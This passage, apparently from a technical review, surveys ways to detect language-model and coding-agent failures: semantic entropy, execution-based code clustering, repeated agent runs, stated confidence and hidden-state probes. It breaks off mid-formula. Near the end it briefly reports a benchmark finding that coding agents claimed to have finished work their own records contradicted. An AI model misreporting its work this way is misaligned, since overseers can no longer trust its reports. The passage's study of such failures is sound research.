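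A score of zero means the sampled answers agreed, but the model may still sometimes give a different one. If it does so 10% of the time, ten samples will miss that answer about 35% of the time.

### The founding results

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open models with up to 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. With the largest model, semantic entropy did slightly better than length-adjusted entropy over wordings, with an AUROC of 0.828 against 0.802 on TriviaQA and 0.767 against 0.753 on CoQA. The number of distinct meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, where ten samples contained 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

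The 2024 *Nature* paper found a larger gap. Farquhar and colleagues tested six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five datasets covering trivia, Wikipedia, biomedicine, real search queries and arithmetic word problems. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. The gap is probably larger mostly because the answers were full sentences, which can be reworded in more ways than the short answers in TriviaQA.

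Longer texts needed extra steps because two samples can differ without contradicting each other. If GPT-4 writes someone's biography twice, one version may cover the person's family and the other their profession. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the biographies into 150 claims, had GPT-4 write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. Two runs of an agent are hard to compare for the same reason.

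Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that a different random seed can change. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. Their claim excludes mistakes learned from bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

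The AUROC of 0.790 counts every wrong answer as a failure, including those the model gives consistently across samples, so it probably understates how well the method detects confabulations. But someone deciding whether to merge a patch needs to know about all the errors, so 0.790 is the more relevant figure.

### Grouping programs by what they do

Comparing text is a poor way to tell whether two programs do the same thing. Ren and colleagues give the example of two functions, one returning the largest item in a list and the other the smallest. They can differ by a single comparison operator, so text-similarity measures group them together. Two correct programs for the same task may also share very little text.

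Programs can be run, though, which gives a more direct test of whether they have the "same meaning". The software runs every sampled program on the same inputs and groups those that produce the same outputs. This works without a test suite because the correct outputs aren't needed, but it does need inputs that make different programs behave differently.

Ordinary semantic entropy depends only on the groups' probabilities, so it treats all disagreements as equally severe, as Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) also measures how much the groups differ.

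He and colleagues run ten programs on ten inputs. For each input, two programs score 0 if they return the same value and 1 if they return different values or only one of them crashes. If both crash, they score 0.8 for different errors and 0.6 for the same error. The distance d between two groups is the average over the inputs. Their main score compares everything with the program the user would actually receive:

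DSDE = Σ pᵢ d(shown, i), summed over all groups i except the one containing the shown program.

The earlier example had groups of 7, 2 and 1 programs. If the user is shown one of the seven, and the group of two differs from it on one input in ten while the single program differs on every input, the score is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.12. If the user is shown the single program instead, and it differs from all the others on every input, the score is 0.9. Semantic entropy is 0.80 nats in both cases, because it measures uncertainty about the task and doesn't depend on which program the user is shown.

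The table shows AUROCs on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style problems. DiffTrust is an earlier method that also runs the programs, but only records whether they agree.

| Model | Tasks passed | Semantic entropy | DiffTrust | DSDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31% | 0.605 | 0.669 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 0.607 | 0.534 | 0.844 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.639 | 0.688 | 0.808 |
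| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.825 |

The semantic entropy baseline used a language model to judge whether programs were equivalent instead of running them, which may explain some of its deficit. DiffTrust does run them and still does poorly, which suggests that the size of the disagreement is informative. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini have almost identical scores in two columns despite very different pass rates, which is odd, and one row may contain a reporting error. However, Gemini and Claude show the same pattern, and Claude Opus 4.5 is much better at programming than most of the models behind the token-entropy results.

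These scores depend on good inputs. By default, He and colleagues created inputs by mutating the benchmark's own test cases, which a team working on new code wouldn't have. When they generated inputs from the function's interface and the task description instead, the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787 on LiveCodeBench and from 0.804 to 0.723 on a set of C++ problems.

BigCodeBench was harder still. Its tasks can involve randomness and side effects, and many allow a range of valid outputs, so requiring identical outputs would put correct programs in different groups. He and colleagues therefore grouped programs by which conditions of the specification they met, and DSDE reached 0.668. That is better than chance but well below the LiveCodeBench figure, and BigCodeBench's tasks look more like ordinary software work.

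Code-MUE, Ren and colleagues' method, draws 100 programs per task and runs them on up to 20 inputs. By default, half of the inputs are boundary cases, such as zero or an empty list, and a language model generates the rest. The method records the share of inputs on which each pair of programs behaves identically and arranges these shares in a matrix. It divides the matrix by the number of programs so that the eigenvalues sum to one, like probabilities, then calculates their entropy and rescales it to between 0 and 1.

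If no two groups agree on any input, the eigenvalues equal the groups' shares, and the entropy before rescaling equals ordinary semantic entropy. For groups of 7, 2 and 1, that is 0.80 nats. If the group of two agrees with the group of seven on nine inputs out of ten, the entropy drops to about 0.46 nats. Partial agreement lowers the score, much as it does in DSDE.

Across eight models, Code-MUE's AUROC ranged from 0.787 to 0.900 on MBPP and from 0.638 to 0.919 on HumanEval. On QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs to repair, it ranged from 0.541 to 0.821. The study tests both Code-MUE and the log-probability baseline on how well they identify tasks that no sample solves, not on how well they judge a single program.

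Ren and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.987 between uncertainty and correctness for GPT-4.1-mini on HumanEval, but this overstates how useful the score would be. They describe correctness as a pass or fail for each task, but such a strong correlation would be very hard to reach with a two-valued outcome, so they probably used the share of samples that passed. Disagreement is bound to follow that share closely, because if 95 of 100 programs are correct, those 95 will mostly behave alike. The AUROC for the same model and benchmark, 0.841, is a better guide to the score's usefulness.

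### Running the same agent ten times

The same idea can be applied to agents by treating a whole run as one sample. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from more than one document. Each agent could search for documents, retrieve one or submit an answer. Mehta ran every question ten times per model, for 8,000 runs, and counted how many different sequences of actions appeared.

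| Model | Distinct sequences in 10 runs | Accuracy with 1–2 sequences | Accuracy with 4 or more | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.619 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.688 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.775 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.714 |

The accuracy gaps are large, but the AUROCs are only moderate. The AUROCs are also somewhat optimistic, because Mehta reports the best of several consistency measures for each model. The best measure was the entropy of the final answers for three of the four models, and the number of action sequences for Gemini. So comparing whole trajectories, which makes this method specific to agents, may add little to comparing final answers.

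Differences in question difficulty also explain much of the link between consistency and accuracy. After controlling for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and about zero for Claude. A team could perhaps identify hard questions more cheaply than by running the agent ten times.

Mehta also tried accepting an answer only when three runs all agreed. For Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, this raised accuracy from 74–82% for a single run to 87–88%, with 54–62% of the questions answered. For Gemini, it raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%. Taking a majority vote of three runs gained at most two percentage points for any model, and it can't correct an answer when most runs make the same mistake.

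Early disagreement was much less informative. Continued agreement between runs at the second step predicted the correctness of the majority answer with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60, so it would do little to help stop a bad run early.

There is less evidence on software tasks. Mehta ran the same four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the models ranked in the same order of consistency, measured by how much the number of steps varied. But the paper gives success rates for only ten of those tasks and doesn't test whether tasks with inconsistent runs were more likely to fail. It shows that some models are more consistent than others at coding, but a team can't use that to decide which patches to distrust.

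### Paying for the samples

Studies disagree about how many samples are enough. Kuhn et al. found no significant gain beyond ten. He et al. found little difference between five and twenty programs, and even three programs run on three inputs gave an AUROC of 0.783. But Ren et al. found that the AUROC of Code-MUE rose from 0.635 with five programs to 0.765 with 25 and 0.782 with 100. One possible reason is that they were predicting whether any of 100 programs would pass, so rare behaviours mattered more.

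Once the samples exist, running them takes little time. The method from He and colleagues took about 5.7 seconds per task, including three to generate the programs. Semantic entropy took about 13 seconds, mostly because a language model had to judge which programs were equivalent. With 100 samples, generation accounts for 93% of Code-MUE's overhead.

Repeated sampling is harder with agents, because each sample is an entire run. Mehta's SWE-bench runs averaged between 10 and 82 steps, depending on the model, so ten runs could take more than 800 steps for one task. The runs also have to be independent. Mehta's agents only read from a fixed set of documents, but an agent that edits a shared database changes the conditions for the next run, and one that sends emails can't safely repeat its task ten times. A team would need a fresh copy of the environment for each run.

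In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) propose a Bayesian estimator of semantic entropy designed to get more information from each sample. Counting how often each meaning appears works poorly with few samples. With two answers, for example, the estimated entropy can only be 0 nats (if they match) or 0.69 nats (if they don't). The Bayesian estimator instead averages the entropy over many possible distributions of meanings, giving more weight to those that fit the samples. It also uses the probability of each sampled answer as a lower bound on the probability of its meaning. If the model gave the exact text "It's Paris" a probability of 0.6, the meaning "Paris" must have a probability of at least 0.6. The researchers use a small training set (200 prompts in their experiments) to estimate how many different meanings to expect.

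The estimator also measures the uncertainty of its result, so sampling can stop early on easy questions and continue longer on hard ones. Across three open models and four question-answering datasets, it needed on average 59% as many samples as the original method to reach the same AUROC. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.737 with two samples, compared with 0.670 for counting, and 0.763 with five samples, compared with 0.734. It can work with one sample, because an answer with a probability close to 1 leaves almost no probability for other answers.

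That advantage probably wouldn't carry over to code. A program of 300 tokens with an average token probability of 0.95 has an overall probability of roughly 0.0000002, which is almost useless as a lower bound on the probability of its behaviour. The estimator would have to rely mostly on counts and on its prior. Unlike the counting version, it also needs access to token probabilities. Training a probe to estimate semantic entropy from hidden states is another way to save money.

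### Temperature can hide disagreement

How much samples disagree depends on the sampling temperature. In a smaller test by Mehta, Claude followed the same sequence of actions in all five runs of every question at a temperature of 0, and an average of 1.7 different sequences per question at 0.7. Its accuracy was 85% at both settings. Because Claude was equally consistent on every question at a temperature of 0, its consistency could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

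The temperature setting can also fail silently. Gemini 3 Pro at first produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs, even at a temperature of 0.7, because the interface didn't fully apply the setting until Mehta changed a second sampling parameter. A team that missed this would have concluded that Gemini was almost perfectly consistent.

In He and colleagues' tests on code, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 increased DSDE's AUROC for GPT-4o-mini from 0.779 to 0.853. Kuhn and colleagues, however, got their best results at 0.5. At 1.5, many answers were meaningless strings of words from the passage, and the entailment model was right about whether two answers matched only 61% of the time, compared with more than 92% at lower temperatures.

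### Mistakes in grouping and more than one right answer

Even with sensible samples, grouping can split one meaning into two, which raises the entropy and causes false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched, where some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The software put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. Grouping can also merge two meanings, which hides real disagreement, as when two programs differ only on an input that nobody tried. For Code-MUE, cutting the number of test inputs from 20 to 4 lowered the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.681. The order of comparison can matter too, since the entailment model may match A with B and B with C but not A with C.

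Tasks with several right answers pose a more basic problem, because correct samples can differ even when the grouping works as intended. If a task asks for any route between two cities, two correct programs can return different routes. Correct programs can also be counted as disagreeing because they are slow. Ren and colleagues describe a counting problem that one model solved with correct but very slow code. Code-MUE never treats two programs that time out as agreeing, so it gave the task a high uncertainty score, although the programs used the same approach.

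Agents run into this problem even more often. Llama used four or more action sequences on 52% of Mehta's questions, made up of 38% where its majority answer was right and 14% where it was wrong. An alarm set at four sequences would therefore be false nearly three times out of four. Comparing outcomes avoids some of these false alarms. For a coding agent, that would mean running each finished patch on the same inputs, regardless of the order in which the agent opened files. The result would again depend on how good the inputs are.

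## Stated confidence, output probabilities and hidden states

Running an agent ten times is often too expensive, so researchers also look for signs of uncertainty in a single run. They can prompt the model to state how confident it is, read the probabilities it assigned to its tokens, or train a classifier on its hidden states. People call all three measures the model's confidence, even though they can differ for the same answer.

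### Three readings of one answer

Suppose a model picks option B in a multiple-choice question. A researcher then asks how confident it is, from 0 to 100, and it writes "95". This number is the model's verbalized confidence. Asking for confidence this way works on any model, including closed ones, because the answer is ordinary generated text. For the same reason, the number need not match anything that happened when the model chose B.

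The token probabilities might look quite different. If the model gave B a probability of 0.55 and A 0.35, B was only a narrow favourite. Raw probabilities are often too extreme, so Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used a separate set of questions to rescale them into calibrated log-probabilities.

A probe uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer for each token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers usually fit the weights to answers they have already marked right or wrong. If most of the answers with hidden states similar to B's were wrong, the probe might give B only a 0.3 chance of being right.

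The same answer now has confidence values of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3. Researchers have to compare each kind of reading with outcomes across many questions to find out which is most useful.

Early work was fairly optimistic. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), whose work Kaddour and colleagues build on, showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. They called this estimate P(IK), the probability "that I know". They also developed p(True). *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a prompt that shows the model examples of right and wrong answers before it judges a new one. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models trained with human feedback could state confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that the stated figures were still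 too high when researchers simply asked for them.

### What stated confidence tracks

Kumaran compared stated confidence with calibrated log-probability in four models that answered without written reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The questions were from a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and from MMLU-Pro, a harder test across many subjects. Log-probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence scored 0.53 to 0.65 on a scale of verbal labels and 0.51 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 100. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time.

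In a later step, each model received its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and format. For log-probability, the difference was close to zero. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer.

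Kumaran tested a simpler explanation for the gap, that stated confidence contains only noisy evidence about the truth. Such confidence would still predict the decision to answer almost perfectly if the model declined whenever its confidence fell below some level. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that log-probability could account for, and the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This makes the simpler explanation unlikely, provided that log-probability captures most of the model's evidence about its answer.

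The advantage of log-probability was much less clear in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Kumaran could calculate log-probability for seven combinations of reasoning model and dataset, and in four of them stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better. This is probably because a reasoning model has usually reached an answer before it writes the option letter, so the probability of that letter reflects little of any earlier uncertainty. The finding matters for agents because most of them reason before they act.

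Stated confidence can draw on something like a confidence level that the model has already computed while answering, though. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied the hidden state of Gemma 3 27B at the line break just after its answer, before the model reaches the request for a rating. They copied this hidden state from a question where the model later gave low confidence into one where it gave high confidence, and the stated confidence fell. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had a much smaller effect.

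This cached state explained substantial variation in stated confidence that token log-probabilities did not. Kumaran and colleagues interpret it as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. In their main setup, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71, so the evaluation contains some information about correctness. But when Kumaran later trained probes at the same position in Gemma 4, the probe for the model's decision to commit reached an AUROC of about 0.94, while the probe for correctness reached 0.66.

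### Why the stated numbers are too high

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They asked Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, then asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, they wrote a second version of the conversation that replaced it with the right answer. They compared how strongly the model favoured high ratings over low ones in the two versions.

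In cases where the model was confident in its wrong answer but became much less confident when the right answer replaced it, about 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, accounted for most of the preference for high ratings. Removing those connections eliminated 74% to 79% of it. The most important components were mainly in the middle and later layers, and most of them recurred across datasets. They responded to whichever answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was right.

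Altering these components made stated confidence much better calibrated. For Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions, replacing the output of ten components with an average cut the calibration error from 0.570 to 0.018. A gentler edit left a larger calibration error, 0.063, but had a lower Brier score (0.146 against 0.161), so it must have separated right from wrong answers better.

It is less clear how the components came to have this effect. Zhao and colleagues suggest that post-training may strengthen overconfidence, citing earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made it worse. But they tested only instruction-tuned models, so they can't say whether the same components inflated confidence before tuning. They also searched for the components using a selected group of errors, and other kinds of overconfidence may have different causes.

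*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in a model's hidden states that separated right from wrong answers and another that tracked stated confidence. The two were nearly at right angles, so moving along one hardly changes the position along the other. The gap between right and wrong answers was 1.88 standard deviations, which would mean an AUROC of about 0.91 if both groups followed normal distributions. That is far above the 0.66 in Gemma 4, so hidden states don't always separate right from wrong answers this clearly.

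Training can bring stated confidence closer to a model's other uncertainty signals. In *SAGE*, Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026) sampled several answers to each question and measured their disagreement. Their measure treats different options or numbers as different answers even when the surrounding text is similar. They then rewarded the model for stating uncertainty that matched this disagreement, without telling it which answers were right.

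After training, the rank correlation between stated confidence and correctness rose from 0.07 to 0.57 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.13 to 0.62 on TriviaQA. Among the half of TriviaQA answers with the highest stated confidence, accuracy rose from 44% to 65%. However, a model that makes the same mistake in every sample will learn to state high confidence in it.

Such training doesn't always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a negative result from its pre-registered experiment on Gemma 3 4B, and a fix devised afterwards. It also reports that entropy from a single pass through the model separated right from wrong answers substantially better than stated confidence did.

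### Coding agents' predictions of their own success

Kaddour and colleagues tested stated confidence on much longer tasks. They gave coding agents built on three of the best models then available 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult changes to real software. The changes averaged 107 lines across 4.1 files. For each task, a separate agent on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the repository but not run the tests.

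Before the run, the estimating agent saw only the task and the original code. During the run, it read the coding agent's record at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After the run, it reviewed the finished patch. In another version of the final review, the agent was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
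| Mean estimate before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after bug-hunting | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the run | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after bug-hunting | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The bracketed ranges are 95% intervals. They are wide because only 22 to 35 of the 100 tasks succeeded, and most of the intervals include 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Estimates made before the run ranked tasks slightly better than the ordinary reviews did in all three models, but the differences are not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence and draws its attention away from the difficulty of the task.

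The overconfidence is much clearer than the differences in ranking. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed runs put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful runs put it below 30%. Always predicting each model's actual success rate would give Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The agents' estimates before and after the run, including those from bug-hunting, scored between 0.26 and 0.77, always worse than the constant forecast for the same model.

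The models' estimates of their chance of success fell during the run but didn't become much more useful. Claude's mean estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. Confidence fell by similar amounts in runs that later succeeded and runs that later failed, and Claude's fell more in the successful ones (46 points against 38). Only Gemini's estimates got better at ranking successful runs above failed ones, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64. An operator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many that were going to succeed.

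### What the bug-hunting prompt changed

Looking for bugs sometimes led the reviewer to a real fault. In a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, a patch that failed had added a missing identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another function would still omit the identifier from the response, and gave it a 25% chance.

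Across all the tasks, the prompt reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's error fell only because the prompt lowered its estimates for successful and failed runs alike, by 11 and 12 points, so the estimates separated the two no better than before. Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary reviews reduced its calibration error to 0.01.

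For the other two models, the prompt may have added some information. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed runs and 5 on successful ones, while Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Neither difference is statistically significant. The extra searching raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

Agreement between models was a weak sign that their predictions were right. Before the runs, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right. That is lower than any one model's success rate, which suggests that a shared prediction of success counted as right only if all three patches passed. With the bug-hunting prompt, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

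Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT reported an average confidence of 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's, but Gemini reported 91% in GPT's patches and 72% in its own. All four averages were too high.

These experiments measured only what the models wrote when asked, so the coding agents' token probabilities might still have identified the bad patches. Developers have since released newer models, and the size of the gap may have changed. *AgentSWE* (October 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found that both the builders and the agents they delivered claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted this. This problem is related, but a false claim of completion isn't the same as a badly calibrated probability.

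### Two meanings of "latent entropy"

Hidden states can also provide an estimate of entropy itself. People sometimes call this latent entropy, but the term covers two quite different measurements.

Semantic entropy probes estimate semantic entropy without requiring several samples at the time of use. Kossen and colleagues first measured the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers to each question and labelled the question as having high or low entropy. They then trained a linear probe to predict that label from the hidden state of a single answer. Training requires repeated sampling but no knowledge of which answers are right.

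The probes predicted high semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They worked almost as well on the hidden state just before the model began to answer. The researchers also gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, even though the probe had not been trained on such passages.

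These AUROCs measure how well a probe predicts entropy, not how well it detects wrong answers. Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness when the test datasets were like the training datasets. On new datasets, the semantic entropy probes did better, with an average AUROC advantage of roughly 0.08 to 0.11 for short answers. They still did not match semantic entropy calculated from ten fresh samples, and both methods miss mistakes that a model makes consistently.

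The other kind of latent entropy comes from systems that reason without writing every step down. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *LaTER* (2026), the system doesn't choose a token at each latent step but feeds the model's final hidden state back in as the next input. The researchers also convert that hidden state into probabilities over the vocabulary and calculate their entropy. These probabilities only show what the model might have written at that point.

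LaTER has the model start writing out its reasoning when this entropy exceeds 7, or when the most likely token would end the text. If the unit is nats, an entropy of 7 corresponds to about 1,100 equally likely tokens, far beyond the normal range for written text. With this rule, Qwen3-14B's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 70.0% to 73.3%, which is only one more problem out of 30. The model also used 32% fewer tokens.

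Low latent entropy did not reliably indicate that the method was working. On some AIME problems, adding latent steps could hurt even though entropy stayed low and ordinary written reasoning already produced the right answer. Latent entropy also differed in scale by more than a factor of ten between problems, and it peaked early in some and just before the end in others. A single threshold will therefore switch too soon on some problems and too late on others. Using such a threshold to detect failures, which Li, Wang and colleagues did not design it to do, would be even riskier.

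### Detecting a bad input without predicting the result

A probe's usefulness depends on what its training labels describe. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some conversations, they replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, such as a value ten times too large or one in the wrong unit. A linear probe trained to recognise these altered conversations reached an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model configurations.

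The same probe performed at about chance when predicting whether the corruption would turn a right final answer into a wrong one (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). The models could apparently encode an earlier error without it determining their answers. Their outputs also gave almost no sign of the error. Four of the five configurations never hedged in their answers, and when asked for a confidence rating, the models chose extreme values, with similar error rates at both ends of the scale.

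Token probabilities were much worse than the probe at detecting the corruption. The best of six signals in each model had an AUROC between 0.574 and 0.694. Peak entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance, for the instruction-tuned models shown. In Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, corrupted conversations had lower entropy than clean ones.

The result is less precise for failure prediction than for detection. The models got 23% to 31% of the clean problems right without extended reasoning, and corruption lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points, so there were few additional failures to predict. Goel and colleagues also trained the probe on corruption, not on final outcomes. Their result therefore shows that a nearly perfect detector of bad inputs may not predict failure at all, but it doesn't rule out a useful failure detector based on hidden states.

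### Probes trained on agents' outcomes

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained probes directly on whether an agent's run succeeded. Their agents worked on Bash commands, SQL queries and short Python programs, with up to ten turns per task. The agents used Qwen2.5-Coder (14 and 7 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-Coder (6.7 billion).

One method, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, measures how the hidden state moves during a run. It compares the states after the task description, the reasoning, the action and the feedback, then condenses the changes into 28 numbers. These include the average distance between neighbouring states and how direct the path was. A logistic model fitted to labelled runs relates these numbers to success.

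The Action Representation Probe uses the hidden states themselves instead of the distances between them. It averages the final-layer states at the end of every action except the command that submits the work. It then compresses the average into 64 numbers and fits a logistic model to predict success.

The baseline averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the run, then uses a fitted curve to convert that average into a chance of success. The table shows the AUROC of each method.

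| Model | Task | Success rate | Calibrated log-probability | Trajectory dynamics | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | Bash | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B | SQL | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B | Python | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B | Bash | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B | SQL | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen 7B | Python | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
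| DeepSeek 6.7B | Bash | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | SQL | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | Python | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The action probe and trajectory dynamics both beat the log-probability baseline in all nine settings. Their average AUROCs are about 0.76 and 0.70, compared with about 0.55 for the baseline. The Bash results are the least certain because that benchmark has only 200 tasks, while the others have about 1,000 each.

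Some of the improvement probably comes from training on outcomes rather than from using hidden states. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a classifier trained on 48 features of the run's token probabilities, uses no hidden states and also averages about 0.70, matching trajectory dynamics. The log-probability baseline is also weak for its kind, since it averages over every token. The action probe's advantage is harder to attribute to these factors, because it beats the trained classifier in eight of the nine settings.

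Mammen and colleagues suggest using the probe during a run to stop an agent before it takes a harmful action. The calculation would take less than 0.05 milliseconds. However, the scores in the table come from averages over every action in a finished run, so they measure detection after the fact and don't show whether the probe could give early warning. A probe that reads only the first few actions could do much worse.

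### Why a good probe is not evidence for entropy

A team can calculate token entropy or semantic entropy without knowing whether any run succeeded. The formula is fixed in advance and rests on the assumption that more uncertainty means more risk. A probe like Mammen and colleagues' doesn't need this assumption, because it is trained on runs already labeled as successes or failures and can use anything in the hidden states that tends to accompany failure.

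The action probe may be detecting uncertainty, but it could also be detecting the type of task or a common but unsuitable approach. If the training runs contain many confident failures of one kind, the probe can learn to flag the next one even though its entropy is low. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that entropy predicts failure. On the same runs, average token probability predicted failure only slightly better than guessing.

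Platt scaling and the action probe both use labelled outcomes, but Platt scaling only rescales an existing score, while the action probe fits 64 weights and a constant to produce a new ranking. Semantic entropy probes are also trained, but to predict entropy instead of correctness.

The extra flexibility makes it harder to know whether a probe will work elsewhere. Mammen and colleagues trained and tested each probe on different tasks from the same benchmark. In SQL, for instance, several questions can concern the same database, so a probe might partly learn which databases are difficult, which would help on the benchmark but not on a company's own data. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes trained on correctness lost their advantage on unfamiliar datasets, even though those tasks were much simpler than agent runs.

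To use such a probe, a team needs access to the model's hidden states, which rules out most closed models. It also needs a reliable way to label at least a few hundred of its own runs. If it switches to another model, it has to collect new hidden states and refit the probe, because the probe's weights only apply to the old model's hidden states.

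## Errors made with low entropy

When a model's entropy is as low for a wrong output as for a right one, entropy cannot flag the failure, though a trained probe might.

### The argument from the shape of the distribution

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 98% and another 2%. The entropy is 0.020 + 0.078, or about 0.10 nats. If the two answers trade places, the entropy is still 0.10 nats, even though the model now favours the opposite answer. The general argument runs as follows:

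1. Entropy depends only on the shape of the model's distribution, meaning the list of probabilities regardless of which output each one belongs to.
2. Whether an output is correct depends on the world, such as the true date of an event or the behaviour that a test suite checks.
3. A model's distribution can have the same shape when its favoured output is wrong as when it is right.
4. Therefore, no threshold on entropy can separate two such cases.

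The argument also applies to semantic entropy, which uses only the probabilities of groups of answers with the same meaning. It doesn't directly apply to probes or to a model's judgement of its own answer, because these can depend on what the answer is.

Any entropy threshold above zero misses every failure with zero entropy. If 30% of failures have zero entropy, such a threshold can catch at most 70% of all failures, however many false alarms a team accepts. Lowering the threshold to zero would flag every output.

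These failures also limit AUROC. Let q be the share of failures with zero entropy and s the share of successes with zero entropy. Even if every other failure scores above every success, AUROC can't exceed

1 − q + qs/2,

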